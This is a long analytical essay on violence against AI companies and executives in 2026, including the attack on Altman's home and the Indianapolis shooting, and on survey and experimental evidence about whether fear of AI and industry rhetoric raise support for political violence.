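AI companies also watch for threats. On 10 September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, on the website Cybernews, that the company was building such a system and listed activism as a "global threat". The progressive magazine The American Prospect had published an investigation by Boguslaw the day before, and his evidence supports a considerably narrower claim than the Cybernews headline.

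His main document is an August job advertisement in which Anthropic sought an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", including terrorism, crime, activism and attacks by foreign states. He also found a podcast in which Anthropic's security managers discussed Samdesk, a company whose alerts they use. One manager recalled learning from Samdesk that a protest near a travelling executive would start earlier than planned. With an hour's warning, the team took the executive to the hotel by another route and through a service entrance. The manager doesn't describe identifying the protesters.

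In July, Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said this catches escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several people involved in incidents later reported to police. That may show the process works, but a company is also more likely to notice and report people it is already watching.

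Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a conversation with its chatbot, Claude. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* recounts the case from The San Francisco Standard. The man had written that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". He later said he was joking, and police did not arrest him. Anthropic would not give officers the messages, so they couldn't judge how serious he was. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, which could face liability if it stayed silent and someone died. But he warned that the more people hate AI companies, the more pressure the companies will feel to report users who shouldn't be targets.

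Anthropic was hiring for this sort of work before the April attacks. Its earlier advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst* came off a jobs website on 3 April, a week before the attack on Altman's home. Anthropic sought applicants with experience in established threat assessment methods, and most of the duties concern physical danger to staff. The advertisement also mentions threats to the company's "reputation", which is more troubling because a critic can damage a reputation without endangering anybody.

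These sources show that Anthropic watches for protests near its executives, tracks people whose behaviour worries it, has reported at least one user to police, and counts activism among the threats an analyst should study. They don't show that it has built a system to track people for opposing AI. The phrase "pre-crime" in the Common Dreams headline is Boguslaw's description, while the manager he quotes spoke of "proactive and predictive and preventative" work. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, and its statement to the Journal came two months before his article, so it is unclear what its analysts would do about an activist who threatens nobody.

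In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) reports that industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as it already does dams and hospitals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organisation, supported this in August, arguing that almost every other critical sector now depends on AI. The designation would let AI companies and federal agencies exchange more information about US citizens. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say it would mainly increase surveillance of individual critics. They are guessing how officials would use it, but the history of the fusion centres makes the guess plausible.

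### Extremism, evangelism and blame

After the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, without saying whose rhetoric she meant (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman complained of an "incendiary" article about him and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He also linked the attack to "great anxiety" about AI, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026).

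The word "extremism" in the July headline can also make an ordinary critic of AI seem partly responsible for an attack, and "evangelism" can do the same to an executive. Both words are too broad. Used loosely, "extremism" puts a woman who complains about her electricity bill in the same category as a gunman, while "evangelism" covers a scientist who hopes to cure cancer as well as an investor who says nobody can stop AI. The base-rate problem weakens the case for both kinds of blame.

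Whether the headline is true also depends on how extremism is defined. If boycotts and angry posts counted as signs of it, AI evangelism would almost certainly be contributing, because the executives' forecasts have clearly helped to turn people against the industry. But that would only be a trivial finding that the industry had become less popular. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage use the word to mean accepting or using violence, which makes the claim much more interesting and much harder to prove.

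At the July panel, two months after Wired's article, both men drew the line at violence. By that standard, a plan to burn down a data centre belongs in a discussion of extremism, but the bills and boycotts in the Philadelphia bulletin don't. Some cases are harder to classify. Lubrano counts anarchists who attack only property, so someone who wrecks a machine because he wants to bring down the technological system would qualify even if he hurt nobody. The members of Stop AI who blocked OpenAI's doors may have broken the law, but they were not violent. American courts protect speech in favour of violence unless it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. A man may therefore lawfully post that data centres ought to burn, although the scholars would call his opinion extremist.

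## How much violence there has been, and what the attackers said moved them

Attacks on people or buildings because of AI are rare enough that the best-known ones can be discussed individually. Counting them all is much harder. Anyone who tries must first decide which incidents to include. On 22 October 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), which examines the record of anti-AI violence and how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

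### What counts as an attack

In *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, Byman and McCabe (2025) drew on 750 attacks and plots since 1994 from CSIS's long-running list of American terrorism. They counted premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by people outside government who wanted to achieve a political goal through its wider psychological effect. For example, an attack by a man on his old boss after he lost his job to a chatbot would count if he wanted to scare other companies out of buying chatbots, but not if he only wanted revenge.

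The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, counts more broadly. Its report *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024. The total of 74 includes violence linked to online radicalisation and grievances as well as to known extremist movements. ISD put seven of the 74 in a separate "grievance-based" category, for people who wanted to harm a particular person or group rather than change society. The vengeful employee might therefore appear in ISD's total but not in CSIS's. ISD also uses "grievance" much more narrowly than Veilleux-Lepage does.

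As Lubrano points out, there is no global database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases misclassify many of them. They often list even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Lubrano wants scholars to review these databases and recode the misclassified attacks.

That would matter a lot because the numbers are so small. ISD found that violence driven by traditionally left-wing causes rose from two incidents in 2024 to seven in 2025. If a researcher decided that two of the seven were really attacks on technology, the remaining increase would look much less dramatic, and anti-technology extremism would seem to have come from nowhere. (ISD itself avoids the broad labels and codes for specific motives, such as white supremacy or militant anarchism.)

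However, recoding can't correct for changes in what reporters pay attention to. Before April 2026, a reporter who heard about a fire at a building site had little reason to ask whether the site was for a data centre, but after the attack on Altman's home, many would. If Lubrano is right, the older figures are too low. The newer ones could also be too high, and both errors would make the growth look steeper than it was.

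### How the total changes with the definition

The number of incidents in the first five months of 2026 depends on the definition. Only one, at Altman's home, had an identified suspect who had apparently written down his objection to AI. Accepting an anonymous note as evidence adds the shooting in Indianapolis. Lubrano's broader category of violence against technology adds a power cut in Berlin, sabotage near the French city of Bourges and an arrest in Rome, for a total of five. Also counting killers who were hostile to technology but attacked something else would add the shooting at a San Diego mosque and make the violence counted much deadlier.

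These totals include only incidents that became well known, so they are not estimates of how much violence there was. They also count connected events as one incident. The man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters the same morning, and a database could reasonably record those as two incidents.

Some incidents are counted as anti-technology violence by mistake. On 12 April, two days after the attack on Altman's home, police investigated possible gunfire from a car nearby and arrested two people. Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) presented this as another attack on him, although it also reported that the police had mentioned neither Altman nor a motive. The police statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Home of OpenAI CEO Allegedly Attacked for a Second Time* (2026) refers only to "a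 residence". According to Gizchina's *Two Attacks Near Sam Altman's Home in 48 Hours*, OpenAI said there was no indication that anyone had targeted the house, and the two suspects faced a charge of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly).

The coincidence is striking, but it is the only reason anyone connected the shot with AI. Including the shot would raise the American total for that week from two to three.

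Minor damage causes a similar difficulty. The Soufan Center notes that people have sabotaged Waymo's driverless taxis ever since the company began carrying passengers in San Francisco, and calls this earlier opposition largely symbolic. Counting every damaged taxi as an anti-AI attack would date the start of the violence to years before the attack on Altman's home and make the total far higher. Most of that total would be vandalism, some of it by people who may have been drunk rather than opposed to AI.

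### Whether the violence is growing

In September 2025 the risk consultancy RANE found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure, but its *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) predicted that AI would inflame existing extremist ideologies and give rise to new ones. The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco came seven months later.

The attacks so far fit RANE's forecast, but two in one week are too few to show a trend. If ISD counted as many incidents in 2026 as in 2025, those two would be less than 3 percent of the year's total. Lubrano sees a longer and quieter escalation, in which the number of people and groups with extreme anti-technology views has risen over about fifteen years. He and RANE may both be right, since RANE was writing about attacks on AI and Lubrano about hostility to technology as a whole.

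Without a database, Lubrano bases his claim of an escalation on his considerable knowledge of the groups rather than on a count. Violence specifically against AI plausibly rose in 2026, because there had been so little of it before. It is much less certain that anti-technology violence as a whole rose.

Peaceful opposition has clearly grown. Data Center Watch, a project that follows local resistance to data centres, counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026. Some of the increase may come from better searching, and a group can be just a few neighbours. These figures measure protest and should be kept separate from counts of shootings. If anything, they suggest that opposition rarely turns violent. Nothing published connects any of these groups to the Indianapolis shooting, the best-known American shooting with an apparent link to a data centre.

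### The man accused of attacking Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of travelling to San Francisco to kill Altman. On 10 April 2026 he allegedly started a fire at a gate of Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt.

He faces state and federal charges. California has charged him with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that those charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May, according to the Associated Press. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that in American law includes incendiary devices. In July a judge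 set 19 August as the date of his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

The evidence about his motive is unusually detailed. Police found a three-part document on him, which the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos summarised in a sworn statement. Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, also records that the suspect apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In the part called "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors, and said that if he was going to call on others to kill, he had to "lead by example". Another part, titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI to humanity. The last part was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take his survival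 as a divine sign to redeem himself.

This case fits Abrams's account of catastrophe warnings better than it fits the other accounts. Neither the FBI's summary nor the prosecutors' press release mentions a lost job, an injury or a data centre near his home. He seems to be the kind of attacker we would expect if talk leads to violence. Veilleux-Lepage could still say the case supports his theory, because he counts fear of extinction as a grievance, but that makes his theory close to Abrams's.

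Moreno-Gama's case fits the theory about inevitability rather badly. Someone who gives a last warning thinks the people he is warning could still act differently. The letter to Altman also implies a belief that a chief executive can change his mind. Moreno-Gama may well have despaired of politics, but the published extracts don't show that he thought AI was unstoppable, and his alleged appeal for others to join him suggests he didn't.

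He apparently did read what executives say, since his document quoted Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a clear example of AI evangelism. But his essay was about extinction, so he presumably quoted the phrase as evidence that AI would soon be powerful enough to kill everyone, and he might have made the same argument without it.

The timing also suggests that fear of extinction wasn't enough by itself. Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's chat server about two years before the attack. PauseAI found no explicit call for violence in his messages there, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Between his joining and the attack, someone killed the insurance executive Brian Thompson, and Luigi Mangione, who is charged with the killing, became a hero to some people online. Lubrano notes that Moreno-Gama reportedly took inspiration from Mangione, and that he suggested "Luigi'ing" chief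 executives in a podcast interview some months before the attack. If these reports are accurate, Moreno-Gama may have taken his motive from the debate about AI but the idea of responding with violence from elsewhere.

But his public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and has since begun treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some California defendants receive treatment instead of a trial, but Ward is not currently asking for it. She accuses the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. The FBI's Matt Cobo, however, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious".

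Both could be right, since people with psychosis can make plans. A defence lawyer has a reason to stress illness, an investigator has a reason to stress planning, and no court had ruled on the question by July. If Ward is right, the warnings about AI may have given the young man something to fear without causing the illness that made the fear so overwhelming, and a generation earlier he might have been terrified of something else.

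Prosecutors have also been more careful about the word "terrorism" than some of the coverage. The Associated Press quoted the US attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that the authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. In U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the same sentence begins with the condition "if the evidence shows" that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials. An attack meant only to punish Altman might not meet that condition, and some databases might exclude it too.

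### The shooting in Indianapolis

Four days earlier, on 6 April, someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* reports that the shooting followed a vote on the project and that the gunman left a message reading "No Data Centers".

Those three words were the only early sign of a motive. They fit the theory of unanswered harm, in which a resident loses a fight over a building and concludes that nobody will listen. Neither the note nor the choice of victim suggests any interest in superintelligence or chief executives' speeches.

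But the same words appear on lawn signs all over the country, and we can't tell from them why the gunman objected. He might have been worried about water or electricity prices, or believed that AI would kill his children, or even been a follower of Kaczynski. The note also doesn't show that he lived near the site, which matters because the theory is about people who have suffered a harm or expect to. Some people also leave notes to mislead the police. I would still guess that the motive was local anger, because that is the simplest explanation, but a suspect's messages or testimony could easily show otherwise.

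Neither HSToday nor the Counter Extremism Project treats the two cases as evidence of an organised movement. The motives also seem to have little in common. If the shooter objected only to the site, building the data centre in another county would have satisfied him, but it would have meant nothing to the other attacker, who wrote an essay on human extinction.

### Anarchists in Berlin, Bourges and Rome

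Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") is the clearest example of violence that predates the current excitement about AI. Left-wing militants have used the name for sabotage around Berlin since 2011. In 2024 they attacked the power supply of Tesla's factory near the city, and in a letter claiming responsibility they accused the carmaker of devouring land, resources and workers. Lubrano writes that early in 2026 the group cut off electricity to thousands of people in Berlin.

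A change in how AI executives talk would hardly affect people who were already sabotaging infrastructure in 2011.

On the same night as the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly damaged electrical facilities near Bourges and cut the power to arms factories in the area. Lubrano includes the sabotage among incidents related to anti-technology extremism. It could just as easily be an example of anti-war militancy, because someone who doesn't object to technology might still want to stop the production of weapons.

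A few days earlier, Italian police detained a man in Rome whom Lubrano describes as an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to abolish industrial civilisation and return to a simpler way of life. He is accused of planning, but not carrying out, terrorist acts under the influence of Kaczynski's ideas, and he allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

The page may be more informative than the arrest. Two hundred thousand people followed an account that expressed extremist sentiments, and Lubrano links it to one suspect. Many of the followers probably liked the pictures of forests or gave its message no thought. McCauley and Moskalenko describe this gap between opinion and action, which makes any theory based on exposure to a message look incomplete, whether the message comes from Kaczynski or a chief executive.

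### Cases with a weaker connection to AI

The shooting at a San Diego mosque was far deadlier than the attacks on Altman's and Gibson's homes, but its connection to AI is much weaker. *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* (Abrams, 22 May 2026) argues that the attackers saw technology as a threat. However, they attacked Muslims at a mosque, not an AI company or data centre. Technology seems to have been a secondary enemy for them, and their closest match in Lubrano's scheme is the eco-fascists.

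Counting the deaths in San Diego as anti-AI violence would be a mistake, because even without their views on technology, the shooters would still have had a hatred that has led other people to attack mosques. The case is useful mainly as a warning that people can combine hostility to technology with almost any other belief.

The Zizians came from circles where people worry a great deal about AI, but their violence seems to have had other causes. Prosecutors have charged several people linked to the group over deaths between 2022 and early 2025. The six dead were a landlord in California, a married couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's associates. Nobody has shown that any of them died because of AI. The landlord had been in a dispute with members who were his tenants, and the agent died in a shoot-out after a traffic stop.

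Beliefs about AI may still have mattered indirectly. A small group that thinks the fate of the world depends on its members could easily become isolated and come to despise ordinary rules, which is close to what Abrams fears. But the group also had extreme views about animals, personal identity and how to respond to threats, so it is a poor test of what catastrophe warnings do. Anyone who blames AI "doomerism" for all six deaths is also including violence that arose from a dispute with a landlord.

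A foiled plot against the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) event at the White House is the hardest case to classify. Its supposed link to data centres may rest on one suspect's contacts, which are weak evidence of his motives and weaker evidence of the motives of anyone arrested with him. The plot shouldn't count as an attack on AI unless stronger evidence appears in the court record.

The table sets out the cases with the explanation that fits each of them best.

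| Case | Status or outcome | Apparent reason | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's home, April 2026 | Suspect pleaded not guilty to state charges; nobody hurt | Human extinction | Catastrophe warnings, perhaps with severe mental illness |
| Gibson's home, April 2026 | Shots fired by an unnamed gunman | Opposition to data centres, from a three-word note | Unanswered local harm, tentatively |
| Gunfire near Altman's home, April 2026 | Two arrests | None known | None |
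| Vulkangruppe, 2024 and 2026 | Sabotage at Tesla; power cut in Berlin | In 2024, Tesla's use of land, resources and labour | Older ideology |
| Bourges, April 2026 | Power cut at arms factories; anarchists allegedly responsible | Unclear | Older ideology, possibly anti-war |
| Rome, spring 2026 | One man detained over an alleged plan | Kaczynski's ideas, allegedly | Older ideology |
| San Diego mosque, 2026 | Fatal shooting | Hostility to technology among other beliefs | Older ideology |
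| White House UFC event, 2026 | Foiled plot | Link to data centres uncertain | None yet |
| Zizians, 2022 to 2025 | Six deaths; several people charged | No known AI motive | None |

### What the attackers cited, and what that proves

None of these people is known to have said that he turned to violence because executives called AI inevitable or promised that it would change everything. Moreno-Gama's document comes closest because it quotes Amodei, but the promise seems to have been part of an argument about extinction. The other reasons, where there are any, concern a data centre or a much older hostility to industrial society. On the face of it, this counts against the headline in The National.

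If attackers don't mention being told that AI is unstoppable, that doesn't refute the theory, because people rarely name the beliefs they take for granted. A man who had heard for five years that nobody could stop AI might write only about extinction, even if what he had heard was part of why he felt politics was hopeless. Veilleux-Lepage's remark was about desperation, and desperate people don't usually explain where their desperation came from. But this defence would work equally well for almost any influence, including violent films and bad schools. Anyone who uses it to stop the attackers' own words from counting against the theory can't then cite those words in support of it.

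A stated motive has other weaknesses as evidence. People who write manifestos usually want to recruit others or look principled, and Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he wanted to prove his sincerity. He therefore had reason to leave out loneliness, illness or a wish to be famous, if any of those played a part. The public also knows his document mainly from an FBI agent's summary. She said she had included only the facts needed to justify an arrest, so she could have left out a passage about, say, his unemployment.

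Other people on PauseAI's server read the same warnings over the same two years, and other residents of Indianapolis lost the same vote, without turning to violence. The opinion these two attackers shared with them is therefore probably not what set the attackers apart. Researchers would need to know what changed in each man's life in the months before his attack, and whether the frightening ideas came before or after that change. Moreno-Gama's medical history and a dated record of what he read could partly answer that, and a trial might reveal both.

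Stated reasons are better evidence of why an attacker chose a particular victim than of why he turned to violence. It is hard to imagine someone who wrote an essay on extinction travelling from Texas to confront an Indianapolis councillor, or someone whose only complaint was a local building flying to San Francisco. This agrees with what Fleming found in Kaczynski's papers, and it means that talk about AI played a real but limited part. If Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors allege, the warnings very probably helped to direct him towards Altman, but his document can't show whether he would have attacked anybody without them.

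## Whether fear and alarming talk raise support for violence

Surveys and experiments involve thousands of people who have not attacked anyone. They can show whether frightened people approve of violence more than calm people do, and whether hearing a message changes people's minds, but they measure opinions rather than violent acts.

### Technological fear

The most direct evidence is a 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, which Abrams quotes in her November article for GNET. It found that American adults who were more afraid of technology tended to be more supportive of political violence, an association it called "robust".

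"Robust" usually means that a relationship persists when researchers change their statistical model or allow for other differences between people, not that the relationship is large. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of people who are unafraid of technology and 13 percent of people who fear it supported violence, that gap could pass every check in a big enough survey, even though 87 percent of the frightened people would not support violence. The sentence Abrams quotes gives the direction of the relationship but not its size.

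An association also doesn't establish whether the fear or the support for violence came first. In July, Abrams wrote that AI's rapid evolution and the "increasingly dangerous narrative around the technology" had led to extremist violence. The study would support that claim only if fear produced the support for violence, but the reverse could be true. Someone who already wants the system destroyed may seek out articles about surveillance and killer robots and become frightened by them.

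A third factor, such as age, could also produce both dislike of AI and support for violence. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, which reanalyses observational and experimental studies from 1995 to 2025, identifies young adults as the most likely supporters. Young Americans also dislike AI much more than older men do, according to the NBC poll that Veilleux-Lepage cites. The two attitudes would therefore tend to appear in the same people even if neither caused the other.

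Researchers can adjust for age much more easily than for a person's whole outlook. The reanalysis groups the predictors of support for violence into political identities, psychological characteristics and attitudes towards the political system. Someone who despises the government may fear what it will do with AI and also be more willing to excuse an attack on the government. *Who Supports Political Violence?* treats feeling unjustly victimised, whether or not the person really has been, as central to such support. Its profile of supporters also matched people who approved of the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, even after adjusting for their support for Donald Trump. People who feel cheated by everyone probably feel cheated by technology companies too.

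"Technological fear" can also cover very different worries. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) found that 49.2 percent of Americans said they were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, 50.7 percent feared companies tracking their personal data, and 47.1 percent feared a collapse of the electrical grid. Fear of a grid collapse is a fear of losing technology, nearly the opposite of Kaczynski's. Far more people, 69.1 percent, feared corrupt government officials. A good test of whether fear of technology in particular matters would compare support for violence among people who fear technology and people who are just as frightened of something else.

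Even if fear of technology makes people more supportive of violence, we couldn't tell from the association where the fear came from. It could come from an executive's speech or a warning about extinction, but just as well from a lost job or a film.

### Support for violence fell in 2026

If alarming talk about AI strongly increased support for political violence, that support should have grown as the talk increased. The best series of surveys of that support comes from the University of California, Davis, which has surveyed a large panel of Americans since 2022.

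*Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* reports that 35.6 percent of the panel thought in mid-2025 that violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 20 political objectives, up from 32.3 percent a year earlier. Support had decreased by mid-2026, according to a preprint announced in *Political Violence*, a fact sheet from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention. The centres' director, Garen Wintemute, concluded that a spiral of escalating violence "is not inevitable". Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, describes a survey ahead of the midterm elections that also found a fall in support, as well as a fall across the political spectrum in people's willingness to commit physical harm.

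The fall in approval of political violence fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. By mid-2026 Americans had heard another year of forecasts about lost jobs and extinction, and the attack on Altman's home had been national news. But the surveys cover political violence in general, and quarrels between the parties probably affect the answers far more than AI does. The overall fall could easily hide a small increase in approval of attacks on AI companies.

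The answers also depend on which objectives people are asked about. Pear makes this point in *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* about the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the 2022 survey, which listed 17 objectives. A survey that asked about stopping a technology that might kill everyone could get quite different answers.

Other polls give much lower figures. Gallup found that 16 percent of Americans consider political violence sometimes acceptable, and a Politico poll in 2025 found that 24 percent thought there were "some instances where violence is justified". Even these figures may be too high, because a person who ticks "some instances" might be thinking of the American Revolution, or of defending himself against a mob. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports that when Ryan Kennedy, a researcher at Ohio State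 University, used AI to draw fuller answers out of people than an ordinary poll does, far fewer of them endorsed violence than the polls suggested.

Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence* adds that many more people support intimidation than support violence itself. Someone who would never shoot at the house of a councillor who voted for a data centre might still approve of frightening him into changing his vote.

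People may also answer differently when a pollster asks about a particular victim. In December 2024, shortly after the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, an Emerson College poll found that 17 percent of voters considered the killer's actions acceptable, which is close to Gallup's figure for political violence in general. But 41 percent of voters under 30 considered them acceptable.

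The Emerson result suggests that, 16 months before the attack on Altman's home, many young Americans were prepared to excuse the killing of an executive. Their anger was about health insurance, so AI executives can't have caused it. McCauley and Moskalenko suspect that a person who thinks the public approves of violence may feel permitted to commit it, so the result could still matter for attacks on people in AI. But respondents risked little by telling a pollster that a stranger's death was acceptable, and some may only have meant that they hated insurers.

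Far fewer people say they would take part themselves. In the 2022 survey, Pear found that under 3 percent of 8,620 respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes. Under 2 percent thought they would be very or extremely likely to shoot someone, even if they believed violence was justified.

Approval of violence and willingness to commit it don't always rise together. In 2025, 52.2 percent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement thought violence was justified for at least one objective, compared with 32.1 percent of strong Democrats. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to say they were very or completely willing to commit it. People who fear technology might likewise approve of violence more often than others do without being more willing to commit it, and a study that measured only "support" wouldn't show the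 difference.

### What experiments have tested

An experiment can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers randomly choose some people to see a message and show the rest a different message or none. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their answers afterwards very probably comes from the message.

The experiment closest to the argument about AI evangelism concerns jobs and trust. Labroots (2026) describes two surveys. In the first, people who thought AI would mostly replace jobs trusted political institutions less than people who thought it would create them, but this is only another association. In the second, which had 1,202 respondents in Britain, telling some people that AI will replace jobs made them trust the political establishment less.

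The British result matters because reading a forecast was enough to produce it, without anyone losing a job. It gives some support to the third step in the evangelism argument, in which listeners come to think that voting or complaining would achieve nothing. But distrusting politicians is very different from approving of violence, and it is also extremely common.

*Fueling the fire* (2026) examines the answers of 1,713 adults to a survey from the 2024 American presidential election. They were asked about their anger and their "external political efficacy", the belief that officials care what people like them think. According to PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*, anger was associated with support for "antisocial" political behaviour among people who felt that officials ignored them. The researchers used that term for actions ranging from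 closing polling stations in the other side's areas to sending threats to party leaders and using violence to express disagreement with the government.

This is almost exactly what Veilleux-Lepage would expect. Anger is more dangerous in people who think no one is listening. It also suggests that a forecast could matter without making anybody angry, by convincing an already angry person that complaining to his representative is a waste of time.

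Still, the two findings come from studies of different people in different countries, and the American survey was not an experiment. An effect can also shrink a lot from one step to the next. Suppose a speech convinces 5 listeners in 100 that officials don't care about them, and 1 in 20 of those then comes to approve of violence. The speech would have led 1 listener in 400 to approve of violence. A typical poll could not detect a change that small, but if every American adult heard the speech, more than 600,000 people would have changed their view.

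Much more research looks at what people think AI will do to the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't pick a favourable analysis later. They wanted to know why AI, which people widely expect to transform work, has not become a strongly polarising issue. The lack of polarisation may itself restrain violence, because people worried about AI find both supporters and opponents on each side of politics, and so don't have a party telling them who the enemy is.

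In 2014 the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe published experiments in which some people saw political messages with mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, and others saw similar messages without them. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. If talk about AI works in the same way, it could have a considerable effect on a few people even if its average effect on the public were close to zero. That would be consistent with Veilleux-Lepage's remarks, which were about the people most vulnerable to extremism.

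Whether a message makes people angry may matter as much as how much it frightens them. Mukherjee, Ben Israel and Canetti, in *Exposure to indirect terrorism and support for violence*, report an experiment on people's reactions to terrorism carried out through computer networks. They argue that such exposure not only frightens people but can also turn their anger against political actors in their own society. Applied to AI, this would make a speech that blames someone riskier than one that only alarms people. A listener who hears that AI might kill everyone will mostly be afraid, but one who hears that a particular executive is knowingly murdering his children will be furious with that executive. Mowshowitz's advice to keep the warnings and drop the accusations relies on the same distinction, though an Israeli-Palestinian study of terrorism supports it only indirectly.

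The researchers in these experiments did not tell people that AI was unstoppable, or that it might cause human extinction, and then ask whether violence against AI companies was justified. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the claim in the July headline.

Such a test would be cheap to run, and most of the text could come from Amodei's 2025 interview with Axios. One group could read only his forecast that half of entry-level office jobs may disappear. A second could also read his remark that nobody can stop the train, and a third could read both statements followed by his assurance that people can still steer it. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, the second group should feel the most powerless and be the most willing to excuse violence, while the third group should respond more like the first. A fourth group could read a warning about extinction, to test Abrams's argument against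 Veilleux-Lepage's.

Even a clear result would show only what people think a few minutes after reading a paragraph, whereas Veilleux-Lepage is worried about people who have heard the message for years. Most participants would also have heard it many times before the experiment, so reading it once more might not change their views even if earlier exposure had changed them a great deal.

### Nearly 200 million worried people

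In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is roughly 197 million of the country's about 270 million adults. In the attacks of 2026, one identified suspect had apparently written about human extinction as his reason.

Some attackers may have escaped notice or kept their motives to themselves. But ten attackers would be 1 for every 20 million worried adults, and 100 would be 1 for every 2 million.

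"Somewhat concerned" is admittedly a mild answer. Most people who give it presumably still go to work and save for retirement, which they wouldn't do if they expected to be dead by 2030. Abrams is writing about people who think the end is near. Even if only 1 percent of the worried are that frightened, they would number about 2 million, and ten attackers would be 1 in 200,000 of them.

Even a stated willingness to be violent does little to identify who will attack. The 3 percent of American adults who say they are willing amount to about 8 million people, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 74 attacks and foiled plots of every kind in 2025. That is more than 100,000 people for each attack or plot. Some respondents were surely joking, boasting or ticking boxes without reading the question.

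This base-rate problem makes fear of AI nearly useless for predicting who will attack, but the fear could still have an effect.

Suppose that without warnings about extinction, 1 worried person in 40 million would attack an AI company in a given year, and that the warnings double this risk. Among 200 million worried people, the number of attackers would rise from five to ten. The warnings would have caused half of the attacks, even though 199,999,990 people heard them and attacked no one. A survey of 10,000 people could not detect this effect, because it would almost certainly include none of the ten attackers.

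So the fact that millions of people listened peacefully to the executives or the campaigners isn't a sufficient defence of either group. But their critics can't treat a belief's popularity as evidence that it is dangerous, and they have no measurement showing anything like a doubling of the risk. Anyone who wants to show that the talk matters has to find its effect in the lives of a few attackers, where it is mixed up with everything else that happened to them.

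Veilleux-Lepage replies in *Beyond Misuse* that grievance is necessary for the violence but not sufficient. That is consistent with these numbers, but it means the theory explains less than readers may have wanted. If 197 million people share a worry, the worry can't explain why one of them travelled to San Francisco and his neighbour stayed at home.

A widespread grievance may explain why a certain kind of violence appears in one decade and not another, while personal circumstances explain who commits it. Loneliness and mental illness existed in 2016, but they led hardly anyone to attack an AI company, because few people had heard of one. Veilleux-Lepage mostly writes about why such violence appears when it does, whereas much of the argument over whom to blame for the attack on Altman's home is about what leads particular people to commit it.

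### Social media as a route to violence

Abrams thinks the few people who fear AI and become dangerous are often radicalized online. In her GNET article, she argues that anti-technology posts can lead people into older extremist movements as well as to attacks on technology. A young man who starts with videos about chatbots taking jobs could therefore end up among eco-fascists, who are mainly hostile to immigrants.

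Her evidence consists of selected cases, which can show that extremists use social media in this way but not how many people saw the same posts and lost interest.

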